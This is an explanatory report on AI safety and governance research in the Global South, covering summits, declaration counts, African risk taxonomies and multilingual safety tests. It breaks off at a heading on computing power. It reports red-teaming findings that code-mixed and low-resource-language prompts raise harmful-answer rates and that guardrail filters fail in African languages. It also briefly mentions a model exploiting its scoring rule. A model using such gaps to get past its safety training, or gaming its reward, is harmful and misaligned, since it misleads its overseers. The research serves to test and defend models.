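# AI safety and governance research in the Global South: capacity, funding and partnerships with Western and Chinese industry

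## What the Global South is and who takes part in AI safety research

AI safety research is technical and empirical work on how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. AI governance research studies the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that guide how people build and use AI. The United States and China dominate AI technology and publish more than half of the research on its safety. The "Global South" is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Asia and Oceania, where most of the world's people live. Researchers there have fewer staff, less computing power and less access to models than those in rich countries, and they often depend on foreign companies, foundations and governments for all three. Estimates of how much they contribute depend first on who is counted.

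### Which countries belong

There is no agreed list of Global South countries. ILINA, a Kenyan programme that trains early-career African researchers in AI safety, gave applicants for its 2025 fellowship a working definition that included the countries usually placed in the Global South, except China and the "Asian Tigers". The Tigers are Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which grew rich through rapid industrialisation. ILINA reasoned that the remaining countries, despite their differences, share many social and economic conditions.

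In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) use "Global South" for Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. This definition also excludes China, which is in East Asia, but it includes Singapore, which affects one of their main figures. Of the eleven members they count in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced AI, only Kenya and Singapore are from the Global South. Under ILINA's definition, only Kenya is.

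The Global South's share of AI safety research depends much more on whether it includes China than on whether it includes Singapore. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced with a Beijing safety institute, counts AI safety papers across 40 countries. China has 9,521, the United States 9,319, India 784, Singapore 745 and Brazil 277. The Global South's share is between 35 and 39 per cent if it includes both China and Singapore, and just over 8 per cent at most if it includes neither. The shares are uncertain because the index groups 1,456 papers under "others", a category that mixes developing countries with European ones. The index's keywords also include privacy and data security, so some of these papers are not ones a specialist would call AI safety.

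Some writers prefer the term "Global Majority", which refers to population rather than geography. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, apply it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation and whose people others have treated as racial minorities. The term still leaves unclear which countries belong. Okolo and Raji describe India as a rising Global Majority country "aside from China", which suggests that China belongs too, but Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, lists the regions of the Global Majority without mentioning East Asia. She also calls India, which launched an AI safety institute in January 2025, the first Global Majority country to have one. Her list includes Southeast Asia, however, and Singapore had designated its institute in May 2024. Figures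 about the Global South or the Global Majority are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether they include China and Singapore.

### Research, testing and access

Okolo uses "AI safety" broadly, for work that makes systems reliable, keeps them in line with human values and stops them from doing serious harm, including both biased decisions today and later catastrophes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an example of work on present-day harms from Argentina, where a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires examined a system that predicted adolescent pregnancies in the province of Salta. The researchers reconstructed its method from published descriptions and found contaminated training data and a biased database. Governance research addresses questions such as whether existing legal standards and tests can help prevent catastrophic risks from AI, and what means governments in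 the Global South have to influence the direction of its development, both of which are on ILINA's list of open questions.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only risks that arise at this frontier. It reports that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Structured tests of what a system can do, tends to do or does wrong are called evaluations. Most are more routine than the weapons tests. For example, the widely used MMLU benchmark is a long multiple-choice exam across many subjects, which researchers have adapted for Indian languages.

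An evaluator's access to a system limits what they can learn about it. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see the outputs. Indian researchers tested four commercial face-processing services this way, using the interfaces the companies sell to software developers, and found that performance fell sharply on Indian faces. White-box access also shows the model's internal workings, so evaluators can look for the causes of failures as well as measure how often they occur. Amnesty International got neither kind of access when it tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link records about its residents, so it published its method and human rights findings instead.

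An open-weight model is one whose numerical parameters anyone can download. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, releases such models. Researchers can examine their internal workings without the developer's permission if they have the processors to run them.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models or advise on their risks. Britain and the United States launched theirs within a day of each other in November 2023. Singapore gave the job to an existing centre for digital trust. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) discusses alongside China's counterpart body, CnAISDA. The *Global Index for AI Safety* also lists Argentina's "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security" among national safety institutions, but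 the unit hardly fits the label. The listing relies on a government notice about new tools against cybercrime, and the Spanish *seguridad*, which can mean safety or security, very likely means security here.

### The summits, 2023 to 2026

Several of the declarations people use to measure participation come from a series of international summits whose host governments issued the invitations.

The series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 backers, including the United States, China and India, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also signed. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) reports that China's attendance was in doubt a month before the meeting. The declaration focused on frontier models and gave their developers the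 main responsibility for safety. It also called for an inclusive international research network on frontier safety and for help for developing countries to build their capacity.

South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records that China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, though one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers in promising to write safety frameworks for their most advanced systems. Ministers issued a separate statement, which Mexico signed although it had not signed at Bletchley. Brazil had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this statement. In November 2024 the network of safety institutes held its first meeting, in San Francisco.

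The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 changed its title from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit", and the declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI. This time China signed, but the United States and Britain declined, as Hao Shinan and Liu Jiaqi recall in an opinion piece for the Chinese news site ECNS (2026).

India hosted the 2026 summit, called the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi. It is the only one of the four host countries that all the definitions above place in the Global South. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. This differs noticeably from the language used at Bletchley.

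*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a pattern in which a few like-minded countries start an initiative and then bring in others case by case. The early AI summits fit this pattern well. Okolo reports criticism of how the organisers of the first three summits chose participants and of how few poorer countries attended. By contrast, the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is open to every member state, and the UN's new scientific panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

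### Counting signatures

The figure that nearly everyone quotes comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body picked seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 member states were party to each. The seven were:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
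- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

Seven states were party to all of them and 118 to none. The regional split is clear even without a definition of the Global South. By UN regional group, the 118 included 48 of 54 countries in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, one in Eastern Europe and none in the Western group.

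Only the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) took part in all seven initiatives, and no other country could have, because one of the seven is a statement by G7 ministers. The count of 118 countries that took part in none is more reliable, but it combines countries that chose to stay away with countries that weren't invited. It also leaves out regional agreements, UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, two General Assembly resolutions, and membership through the European Union or the African Union. Slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence show that only nine of the 118 are among the 60 leading AI nations. So most of the 118 have little AI activity of any kind, and their absence from safety talks is part of that.

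The count is also two years old, and no comparable one seems to have replaced it. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) repeats it, and Hao and Liu were still citing it in July 2026. Membership has since changed. Morocco decided to join the Global Partnership on AI after a ministerial meeting in Belgrade in 2024, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), whose sample includes Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and India, finds fourteen of the twenty in that partnership and sixteen among the Friends of the Hiroshima AI Process, the supporters of a G7 initiative on advanced AI. But the researchers used participation in international AI governance as one check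 on their selection, so high membership was to be expected and is not evidence about the other 170 or so countries.

The World Internet Conference pairs the UN figure with a finding from the *Global Index for AI Safety* that only 6 of 40 countries have signed all five key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. The six are the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The five items fit that description only loosely, since two are statements on military AI and another is attendance at the San Francisco meeting of safety institutes. In the index's own table, 20 of the 40 countries signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement, including India, Chile, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The sample is also a problem because South Africa is the only African country in it. Kenya is left out, although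 it is a member of the institutes' network.

### What signatures miss

Foreign ministries or heads of government decide whether to sign, so a signature, or the lack of one, is weak evidence of whether a country's researchers work on AI safety. South Africa and Colombia signed none of the index's five government items, yet Okolo names AI Safety Cape Town and AI Safety Colombia as groups that do safety research. Similar groups exist in Brazil and Southeast Asia. Argentina also signed none of the five items but ranks thirteenth of 40 in the overall index, ahead of India, presumably in part because of its security unit.

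The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a policy survey of 135 countries, examines whether governments carry out their AI frameworks and the work of civil society organisations. It was not designed to count safety researchers or their results.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for independent audits and assessments of AI systems in the Global South published over the past decade. They found fewer than twenty, most of them in India and a handful of Latin American countries, and no fully published audit of a deployed system in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. They write for the foundation of Eticas, an auditing organisation that would gain from more demand for audits, and their strict definition excludes journalism, policy studies and general tests of language models. But even a count several times higher would still be small compared with the 234 algorithms documented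 in Latin America's public sector alone.

Countries can also take part in a study without controlling its content, as the *International AI Safety Report* shows. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, India, Indonesia and the Philippines all nominated members of its advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the content. None of the 33 named lead writers, chapter leads and other writers gives an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. They are independent researchers or work at Western institutions, and the only clear exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. Affiliations show where people work, which may not be where they come from. The senior advisers include professors from Brazil and Chile, but they too were commenting on other people's text.

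## Which risks to study, and what local testing adds

Researchers with few staff and little money can study only a few of the questions about AI risk, and those who work on developing countries disagree about which to choose. Some would concentrate on catastrophes that future systems might cause, while others would start with the harm that existing systems do in banks, clinics and welfare offices. Many governments care more about getting access to AI than about either kind of risk.

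### Three priorities

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that the most advanced AI systems will affect every country. They wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at or above human level, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six dangers. Companies could automate the work they now send to countries with cheap labour. AI could make armed conflict deadlier and surveillance cheaper for autocrats. It could also manipulate people far more effectively than anything before it, and entrench Western cultural norms. The sixth danger is that systems pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare could cause mass death, possibly human extinction.

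Only the sixth risk would threaten every country in much the same way. The other five depend on local weaknesses, and the evidence for them is uneven. The paper's evidence on manipulation, for example, does not measure how easily an AI system persuades people. The paper cites surveys in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do, and adds that adult literacy in Sub-Saharan Africa was 66 per cent in 2020, against 89 per cent worldwide.

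The paper's main premise is that a country can't protect itself by regulating at home. If a government blocks a model, people can still reach it through a virtual private network, as some internet users in China do with blocked sites. The data centres that run the model may also be abroad. According to the paper, no regulator in the Global South was known to have investigated the use of AI in its own society. The paper concludes that these countries need to influence AI systems while developers are still building them. This is convincing for a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser, but much less so for surveillance systems, because the state is often the buyer and could decide not to buy them.

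Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, would start with deployment risks, which come from how institutions use a system in a particular place, rather than model risks, which come from what the system is capable of. She works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. Her examples of deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers and a welfare system that allows no appeal. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still do this sort of harm, because the tests don't examine how institutions use it. Transparency reports also depend on local institutions, since they protect people only where a court, a regulator or a newspaper acts on what they disclose.

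Orembo accepts that AI deception and help with biological weapons are legitimate concerns, but complains that international bodies hardly measure any other risks. She cites the UN's scientific panel on AI, which reported that machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Safety tests rarely include the languages in which this happens.

One difficulty is that several of her examples don't need advanced AI, or any AI. A simple formula can exclude informal workers from credit, and the remedy for a wrongly refused welfare claim is a right of appeal. Whether research on such cases counts as AI safety depends on the definition. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reproduces a broad one from the Global Center on AI Governance, which covers ethical, socioeconomic and environmental harms as well as existential ones. But it is limited to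 "highly advanced AI systems", so a basic credit score would fall outside it. The other difficulty is that research on a catastrophe is of little use unless it is done beforehand, whereas a court can compensate someone for an unfair loan decision years later.

The case for putting development first is rarely argued on its own, though its premises are easy to find. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 physicians, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization says universal health coverage requires 4.45. If AI lets each nurse treat more patients, more people die each year without it, and those deaths are certain in a way that a future catastrophe is not. In its 2024 strategy, the African Union proposes faster adoption of AI in health, agriculture and education.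 In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes that over 100 countries co-sponsored an American resolution at the UN General Assembly that stressed a fair distribution of AI's benefits.

The premise that AI is what countries in the Global South lack is weak. *AI in the Global South* (Okolo, 2023) describes opportunities for these countries but lists internet and electricity connections among the obstacles. Only 40 per cent of health facilities in Sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. AI's benefit is also unproven for patients missing from the training data, and only about 1 per cent of the world's health data comes from African countries.

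Still, supporters of putting development first are right that a clinic without a doctor should compare an AI assistant with the care its patients get now, which may be very little. The clinic could reasonably accept an error rate that a London hospital would reject. But it would have to know the error rate in its own patients' language, which Orembo also wants measured. So the second and third views call for some of the same research, even though they sound opposed.

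### Influence over frontier developers

The argument for putting catastrophic risk first also depends on developing countries being able to affect what the leading companies build. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written shortly before the Bletchley summit, sets out why policymakers in rich countries might doubt that they can. These policymakers might think that small groups agree faster, and that only the few countries producing most of the cutting-edge technology need to coordinate.

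Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, replied with four routes to influence:

- Some countries may host the supercomputers or data centres that train advanced models.
- Developers hire people in these countries to rate models' answers, and train the models on the ratings.
- Local groups may be able to modify open models and make them more dangerous.
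- Developing countries have often influenced international rules, including those on climate change and intellectual property.

The first route helps only countries with large data centres, and one of the two named in the abstract is Singapore, which some definitions of the Global South exclude. The second gets weaker as developers replace human ratings with ratings by other models, a method that the 2024 paper describes. The third gives other governments a reason to include these countries, but it puts little pressure on OpenAI or Google. The advocacy group Encode Justice (2025) similarly argues that if regulation leaves out the Global South, companies can exploit the differences between national rules.

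International rules look more promising, at least on the historical record, but the comparison with climate and patents is limited because those negotiations produced binding treaties. Safety institutes test frontier models under voluntary arrangements with the companies, as Orembo points out, so even a government with an institute can't insist on access. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, a delegate from Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. South Africa asked for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries, but companies had no obligation to respond to either country.

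Abungu and colleagues recommended expert study groups, national policies and coalitions to press companies and Western governments. None of these measures obliges a developer to change a model, so most developing countries have little direct influence over frontier developers. Their researchers can, however, offer evidence that developers lack and would find hard to collect without them, such as how a model behaves in Hausa or in a clinic with no electricity.

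### A taxonomy of severe risk for Africa

Ireri and colleagues try to identify which evidence of this kind would matter for catastrophic risk. The group, which includes Abungu and Okolo, comes mostly from ILINA or a safety hub at the University of Cape Town. They define a severe AI risk by its result, how it comes about and two further tests.

Ireri and colleagues begin with what they call the portability problem. Evaluators usually design a test in one setting and assume that the result holds in others. That assumption can fail because the test examines only the model's output and ignores the people and infrastructure around it, or because it includes them in a form that doesn't exist elsewhere. Ireri and colleagues think both errors are likely in Africa, where essential services have little spare capacity and depend heavily on one another. When the power fails, a clinic can lose refrigeration,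 its records and its connection to any AI system at once. More local tests would cover more of these combinations of failures, though never all of them.

#### The threshold

Ireri and colleagues count a harm as critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs 5 per cent of a country's annual GDP. They chose a percentage because company frameworks use absolute sums. OpenAI's framework refers to hundreds of billions of dollars, as did the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy, which they cite and which Anthropic has since rewritten. Few African economies could ever lose that much. For a country with a GDP of $20 billion, the 5 per cent threshold is $1 billion, while $200 billion is ten years of output.

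| Economy | GDP | 5% threshold | $200 billion loss as a multiple of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $0.82 billion | $41 million | 243 |
| Hypothetical country | $20 billion | $1 billion | 10 |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | $3,600 billion | $180 billion | 0.06 |

The British threshold is close to the companies' own, which suggests that they chose a figure that suits a large, rich economy. But in any economy above $4 trillion, 5 per cent is more than $200 billion, so a company that switched to the new rule would become less cautious about the United States and China unless it applied whichever figure was lower. The 5 per cent rule is also not always stricter than American state law. California and New York both set their economic threshold at $1 billion, which is lower than Kenya's $6.5 billion and the same as that of the country with a $20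 billion economy.

Ireri and colleagues instead set their thresholds for deaths as absolute numbers. They derived a second threshold, for faster harm, from recent atrocities and political crises in Africa, such as the killing of hundreds of civilians in Axum, Ethiopia, within about a day in 2020. Under it, hundreds of deaths or grave injuries within weeks also count. An absolute number is easy to defend because it treats every life equally, but a disaster in a very small country has to affect a far larger share of the population to qualify.

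#### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The second part of the definition explains how harm occurs. A hazard is the source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets it do damage, and exposure is how much people and systems come into contact with both. The paper's example is the malaria eradication campaign that the World Health Organization began in 1955. The parasite was a hazard in many regions, and the campaign used much the same methods everywhere. It succeeded in many places but failed in much of Africa, where health services were weak and far more people were at risk.

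An invented case shows how this works for AI. Suppose the country with the $20 billion economy puts an assistant based on a frontier model into 1,000 clinics. During an outbreak, 12,500 patients a week consult it in a language with little digital text. An update makes it mistranslate a danger sign and wrongly tell 8 per cent of them, or 1,000 a week, to go home. Overworked nurses catch 600 of these mistakes each week, and a quarter of the other 400 patients die. Power cuts disrupt the clinics' reports, so the health ministry takes eight weeks to notice, and by then 800 people have died.

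The mistranslation is the hazard, the shortage of nurses and the broken reporting are vulnerabilities, and the 12,500 weekly patients are the exposure. If another country used the same assistant, but its nurses caught 950 of the 1,000 mistakes and its ministry noticed within two weeks, 25 people would die. A test of the model alone would give the same result for both countries.

#### Amplification and suddenness

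The 800 deaths meet the faster threshold, though the economic loss would probably be well below $1 billion. But Ireri and colleagues add two tests. The first, amplification, requires that the harm be critical only because frontier AI was involved. Suppose that nurses working without the assistant would have wrongly sent home 200 patients a week, with 400 deaths over the eight weeks. The assistant has then doubled the death toll, but the outbreak would have killed hundreds of people anyway, so the case fails the test on a strict reading. It passes if only the 400 additional deaths count. The wording fits the strict reading better, but that reading seems a poor way to assess a system that caused 400 additional deaths.

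To count as a severe AI risk, harm must also be sudden. The taxonomy excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as 1,000 deaths over a decade, and classes it as a societal impact that needs different methods. If the clinic assistant caused its 800 deaths over ten years, it would no longer be a severe AI risk. Most of Orembo's examples would also be excluded, since she describes them as "slow violence". The taxonomy gives people who worry about catastrophe a good reason to study local conditions, but it is little help to those who want to study everyday harm. The paper says that the taxonomy doesn't handle entirely new kinds of danger either.

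#### Building a threat model with few resources

Before testing a system, evaluators need a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong and how. Ireri and colleagues review four standard methods and suggest how to adapt each one.

Reference class forecasting starts from what happened in similar cases. For the clinic assistant, these might be earlier outbreaks and earlier failures of medical technology in the region. The method needs little more than desk research and public databases, so the paper recommends it where money is short. It works badly when records are sparse or the technology has no real precedent, and both are common here.

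In structured expert elicitation, specialists put probabilities on their judgements, and the organisers give more weight to those who did well on questions with known answers. The proposal is to divide this work where technical expertise is scarce. AI specialists, possibly abroad, would estimate how often the assistant mistranslates, and local nurses and health officials would estimate how many mistakes staff catch. In the invented case both numbers matter equally, and a foreign laboratory has no way of knowing the second. The results still depend on who counts as an expert.

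Scenario planning means considering several plausible futures and checking whether the planned response would work in each. It is cheap, and it suits places where most people are offline because planners can trace indirect effects, such as a false claim written by AI reaching a village by radio. The method works less well for gradual decline.

System-theoretic process analysis, the most demanding of the four methods, treats an accident as a failure of control. An analyst would draw the chain from assistant to nurse to patient to ministry and ask what happens at each link if information arrives late or not at all. The remedy might be to have the assistant refer every patient to a nurse when its connection drops. Ireri and colleagues recommend this method for weak states and include the state's ability to enforce rules as one of the variables. They also say it takes a lot of resources and an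 analyst who knows the system well, which weak states are unlikely to have.

For countries at war, the paper suggests combining several techniques in a model that includes local grievances and armed groups. More generally, it advises starting with a rough assessment and going deeper only where a risk might cross the threshold. The paper doesn't test any of its proposed methods on a real system, and it acknowledges that a very local evaluation may arrive too late to affect a deployment decision.

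#### Whether Africa has its own kind of misalignment

The risks discussed so far are existing dangers that AI makes worse. Misalignment is a danger from the model itself, which pursues something other than what people intended. Ireri and colleagues ask whether it could take a specifically African form and conclude that it probably couldn't. The mathematical procedure for training a model and the main architectures are the same everywhere, and a model that has learned to exploit a flaw in its scoring rule will do so wherever it runs. Data differ between places, but Ireri and colleagues treat African data as a sample from a single human distribution. They therefore see a failure in Africa as a case of distributional shift, a mismatch between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which people use it. They expect Africa to expose universal failures more often than it creates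 new ones.

They offer no experiment for this conclusion, which follows almost directly from the definitions. If every surprise in a new setting counts as distributional shift, no form of misalignment can be unique to one setting. In practice, this means that a failure researchers in Nairobi find in Swahili may reveal a flaw in the model that matters to users everywhere, which gives the developer a reason to listen.

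### Safety tests in low-resource and mixed languages

Local testing can produce figures like the 8 per cent error rate in the clinic example. Independent researchers have begun to measure something similar, mostly by checking whether models refuse harmful requests in languages other than English. The safety institutes have also run multilingual tests.

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises four earlier studies, all with Banerjee as first author. One tested open models such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi on 3,150 harmful or borderline prompts across ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The models gave unsafe answers far more often in low-resource languages and languages with non-Latin scripts, though the summary includes no rates. Another covered 11 cultures and found that small and medium models with acceptable toxicity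 scores still gave answers that local annotators judged harmful or insensitive.

In the most striking result, harmful answers rose from about 9 per cent in English to about 69 per cent with code-mixing, which means combining two languages in one sentence, as many Hindi and English speakers do every day. The rate was over 90 per cent in some Arabic and Hindi cases. The summary doesn't name the models or give the number of prompts for this result, so it's hard to know how far it applies.

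In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) found nothing similar in African languages. Across the six models in their main mixed-language results, harmful answers were on average slightly less common with mixed prompts than with prompts entirely in an African language. Each model's rate on mixed prompts was either lower than on the English versions or less than a percentage point higher. GPT-5.2's rate was 9.3 per cent in English and 10.1 per cent in mixed language. The two teams used different languages, models and prompts, any of which could explain the gap, but 69 per cent is clearly not a general failure rate for mixed-language prompts.

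Akinode and colleagues' larger experiment used 543 harmful prompts per language. They compared English with Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba on 16 models, and tested isiXhosa on most of them. They classified each reply as harmful, a refusal, or off-target, meaning that it neither helped nor refused, usually because the model seemed not to have understood. Each cell in the table shows the figure for English first, then the average for the six African languages.

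| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Refusals (%) | Off-target replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9 / 38.1 | 56.3 / 17.8 | 3.8 / 44.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 / 9.3 | 90.7 / 83.1 | 3.5 / 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 / 32.6 | 81.0 / 43.4 | 5.0 / 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 / 7.5 | 80.7 / 79.9 | 8.4 / 12.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.1 / 21.9 | 79.1 / 60.1 | 3.8 / 18.0 |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8 / 17.2 | 78.1 / 62.7 | 6.1 / 20.1 |

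On average, the models refused much less often in African languages than in English but were hardly more likely to give a harmful answer. Off-target replies made up most of the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, is a clear exception, with more than twice as many harmful answers in African languages as in English. GPT-3.5 looks no more dangerous in African languages than in English, but only because 44 per cent of its replies were off-target.

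Even the small average rise in harmful answers is uncertain, because GPT-4.1 classified the answers and often disagreed with native speakers. When native speakers checked a sample of 1,500 answers from five of the models, GPT-4.1 matched their majority view only 65 per cent of the time, with 80 per cent agreement in Swahili and 57 per cent in Amharic. A difference of 1.4 points means little at that level of accuracy. The shift towards off-target replies is ten times as large and much harder to dismiss.

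The team also report that prompts adapted to African settings exposed more failures than direct translations. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2.6 per cent of the translated prompts, averaged across English and the African languages, and to 12.2 per cent of the locally written ones. Part of this gap arose because the researchers had used GPT-5.2 to remove locally written prompts that it refused easily. The rate also rose in English alone, from 1 to 9.3 per cent, so much of the difference comes from what the prompts ask rather than the language.

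A test that counts only harmful answers can make a model look safe when it has simply failed to understand the prompts. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Three older open models refused many English prompts but no Yoruba ones, and GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. The researchers recommend publishing a measure of comprehension next to every safety score. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood all three languages and still gave few harmful answers, so better comprehension doesn't have to make a model less safe.

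The newest large test, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), scores models out of 100 on how well they handle risk and, separately, on the quality of their language. It has about 1,000 test prompts in each of ten African languages, half of them harmless. Many of the team belong to Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna got 96.7 for risk in African languages and 98.8 in English. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 82.7 and 87.8. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got 32.2 and 76.0, and its language score fell from 74.1 in English to 8.4 in African languages. Another OpenAI model assigned the scores, which may have biased them towards Luna. The scenarios also came from Grok 3, although native speakers checked them.

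If these scores are roughly right, safety training now carries over well to languages other than English in at least one leading model, but badly in small open ones. Small open models are also the ones that a clinic with little money and a poor internet connection is most likely to be able to run. They typically fail by giving an answer that makes no sense, which is safe when the request is harmful but leaves a patient with an ordinary question without help.

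Many services screen prompts with a separate guardrail model, but these filters don't solve the problem on their own. Azime and colleagues tested whether several of them could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones in African languages. Nearly half scored 53 or lower on a scale where guessing would get about 50. The team then trained a small filter on their own data, and it performed about as well as far larger models.

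Local researchers can make other repairs too. In the studies that Banerjee and colleagues summarise, adjusting about 3 per cent of a model's parameters made it safer in all ten languages without reducing its general ability. Corrections made in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada, so a developer's update may not help people who use those languages. Users can't make such repairs to a closed model themselves, and the repairs can have side effects. When Azime and colleagues trained two small models on examples of good refusals, one model's score for recognising unsafe prompts in African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8. The other model improved mainly in English and got worse at identifying the type of harm.

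## Shortages of staff, computing, model access and data

Tests such as TukaBench and AfriGuard required native speakers, programmers, access to the models and enough money to send the models thousands of prompts. Many university groups in the Global South lack at least one of these. A shortage that makes one kind of study impossible may hardly affect another.

To find out how often a frontier model gives harmful answers in Hausa, and why, a university team in northern Nigeria would need trained staff, computing power, access to the model and test prompts in Hausa. It would also need an institution that would still employ its staff when the next model came out.

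### Trained staff

The Nigerian team would have little trouble finding Hausa speakers, who might be very hard for a London laboratory to find. The team would have more trouble finding someone to write and run the test software, and someone who knows safety research well enough to choose what to test.

Without such specialists, local researchers can end up supplying data for other people's studies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In one of them, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria contributed fetal ultrasound scans to a study led by researchers in Barcelona. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions were credited as co-authors, but only for collecting images. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so the need for expensive hardware can't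 explain why no African institution did the analysis. Adan and colleagues attribute this to missing expertise, weak institutional capacity and a lack of authority over the study.

The shortage of specialists starts at school. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 70 per cent of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. Universities in the Global Majority have added AI courses, but many lack up-to-date curricula and specialised lecturers. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that Britain, the United States and Canada offer the vast majority of university AI courses taught in English. It also noted that data on courses in poorer countries are limited, especially for those taught in other languages, so the comparison could easily miss a good programme in Portuguese or Arabic.

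Some countries are catching up. According to the same report, India's concentration of skilled AI workers has grown by 263 per cent since 2016. This growth rate gives little indication of how many such workers India has, and most people with AI skills don't work on safety.

### Emigration, visas and publishing

If the team trains a good programmer, it may not keep them. The United States is the main destination for AI researchers, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes growing recruitment by the United States, China, Britain and other European countries, some of which offer special immigration routes. Students from elsewhere often depend on institutions in the leading countries for their degrees and careers, which gives them another reason to leave.

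Visa rules and the cost of attending also keep qualified researchers from poorer countries away from major conferences. A Nigerian researcher can find it easier to move to a rich country permanently than to visit one for a week. Missing conferences gives researchers fewer chances to meet the collaborators abroad whom they often need to get computing power and publish in leading venues. Some journals also charge publication fees that researchers in poorer countries cannot afford.

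All the top journals and conferences publish in English. Measures of research output often count only papers published there, so they miss studies in Spanish or Indonesian, however good. The measured gap between rich and poor countries is therefore probably somewhat larger than the real one.

The report gives no figures for emigration or refused visas, so it's impossible to tell whether the field loses a few people a year or most of its graduates this way. People who leave don't necessarily stop contributing. Cecil Abungu, who co-wrote several of the papers on African AI risk discussed earlier, was a doctoral student at Cambridge when he and two colleagues published a plan for African safety capacity in 2025. But a programmer who now works full-time for a laboratory in California can't run tests for a team in Nigeria.

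### Computing power

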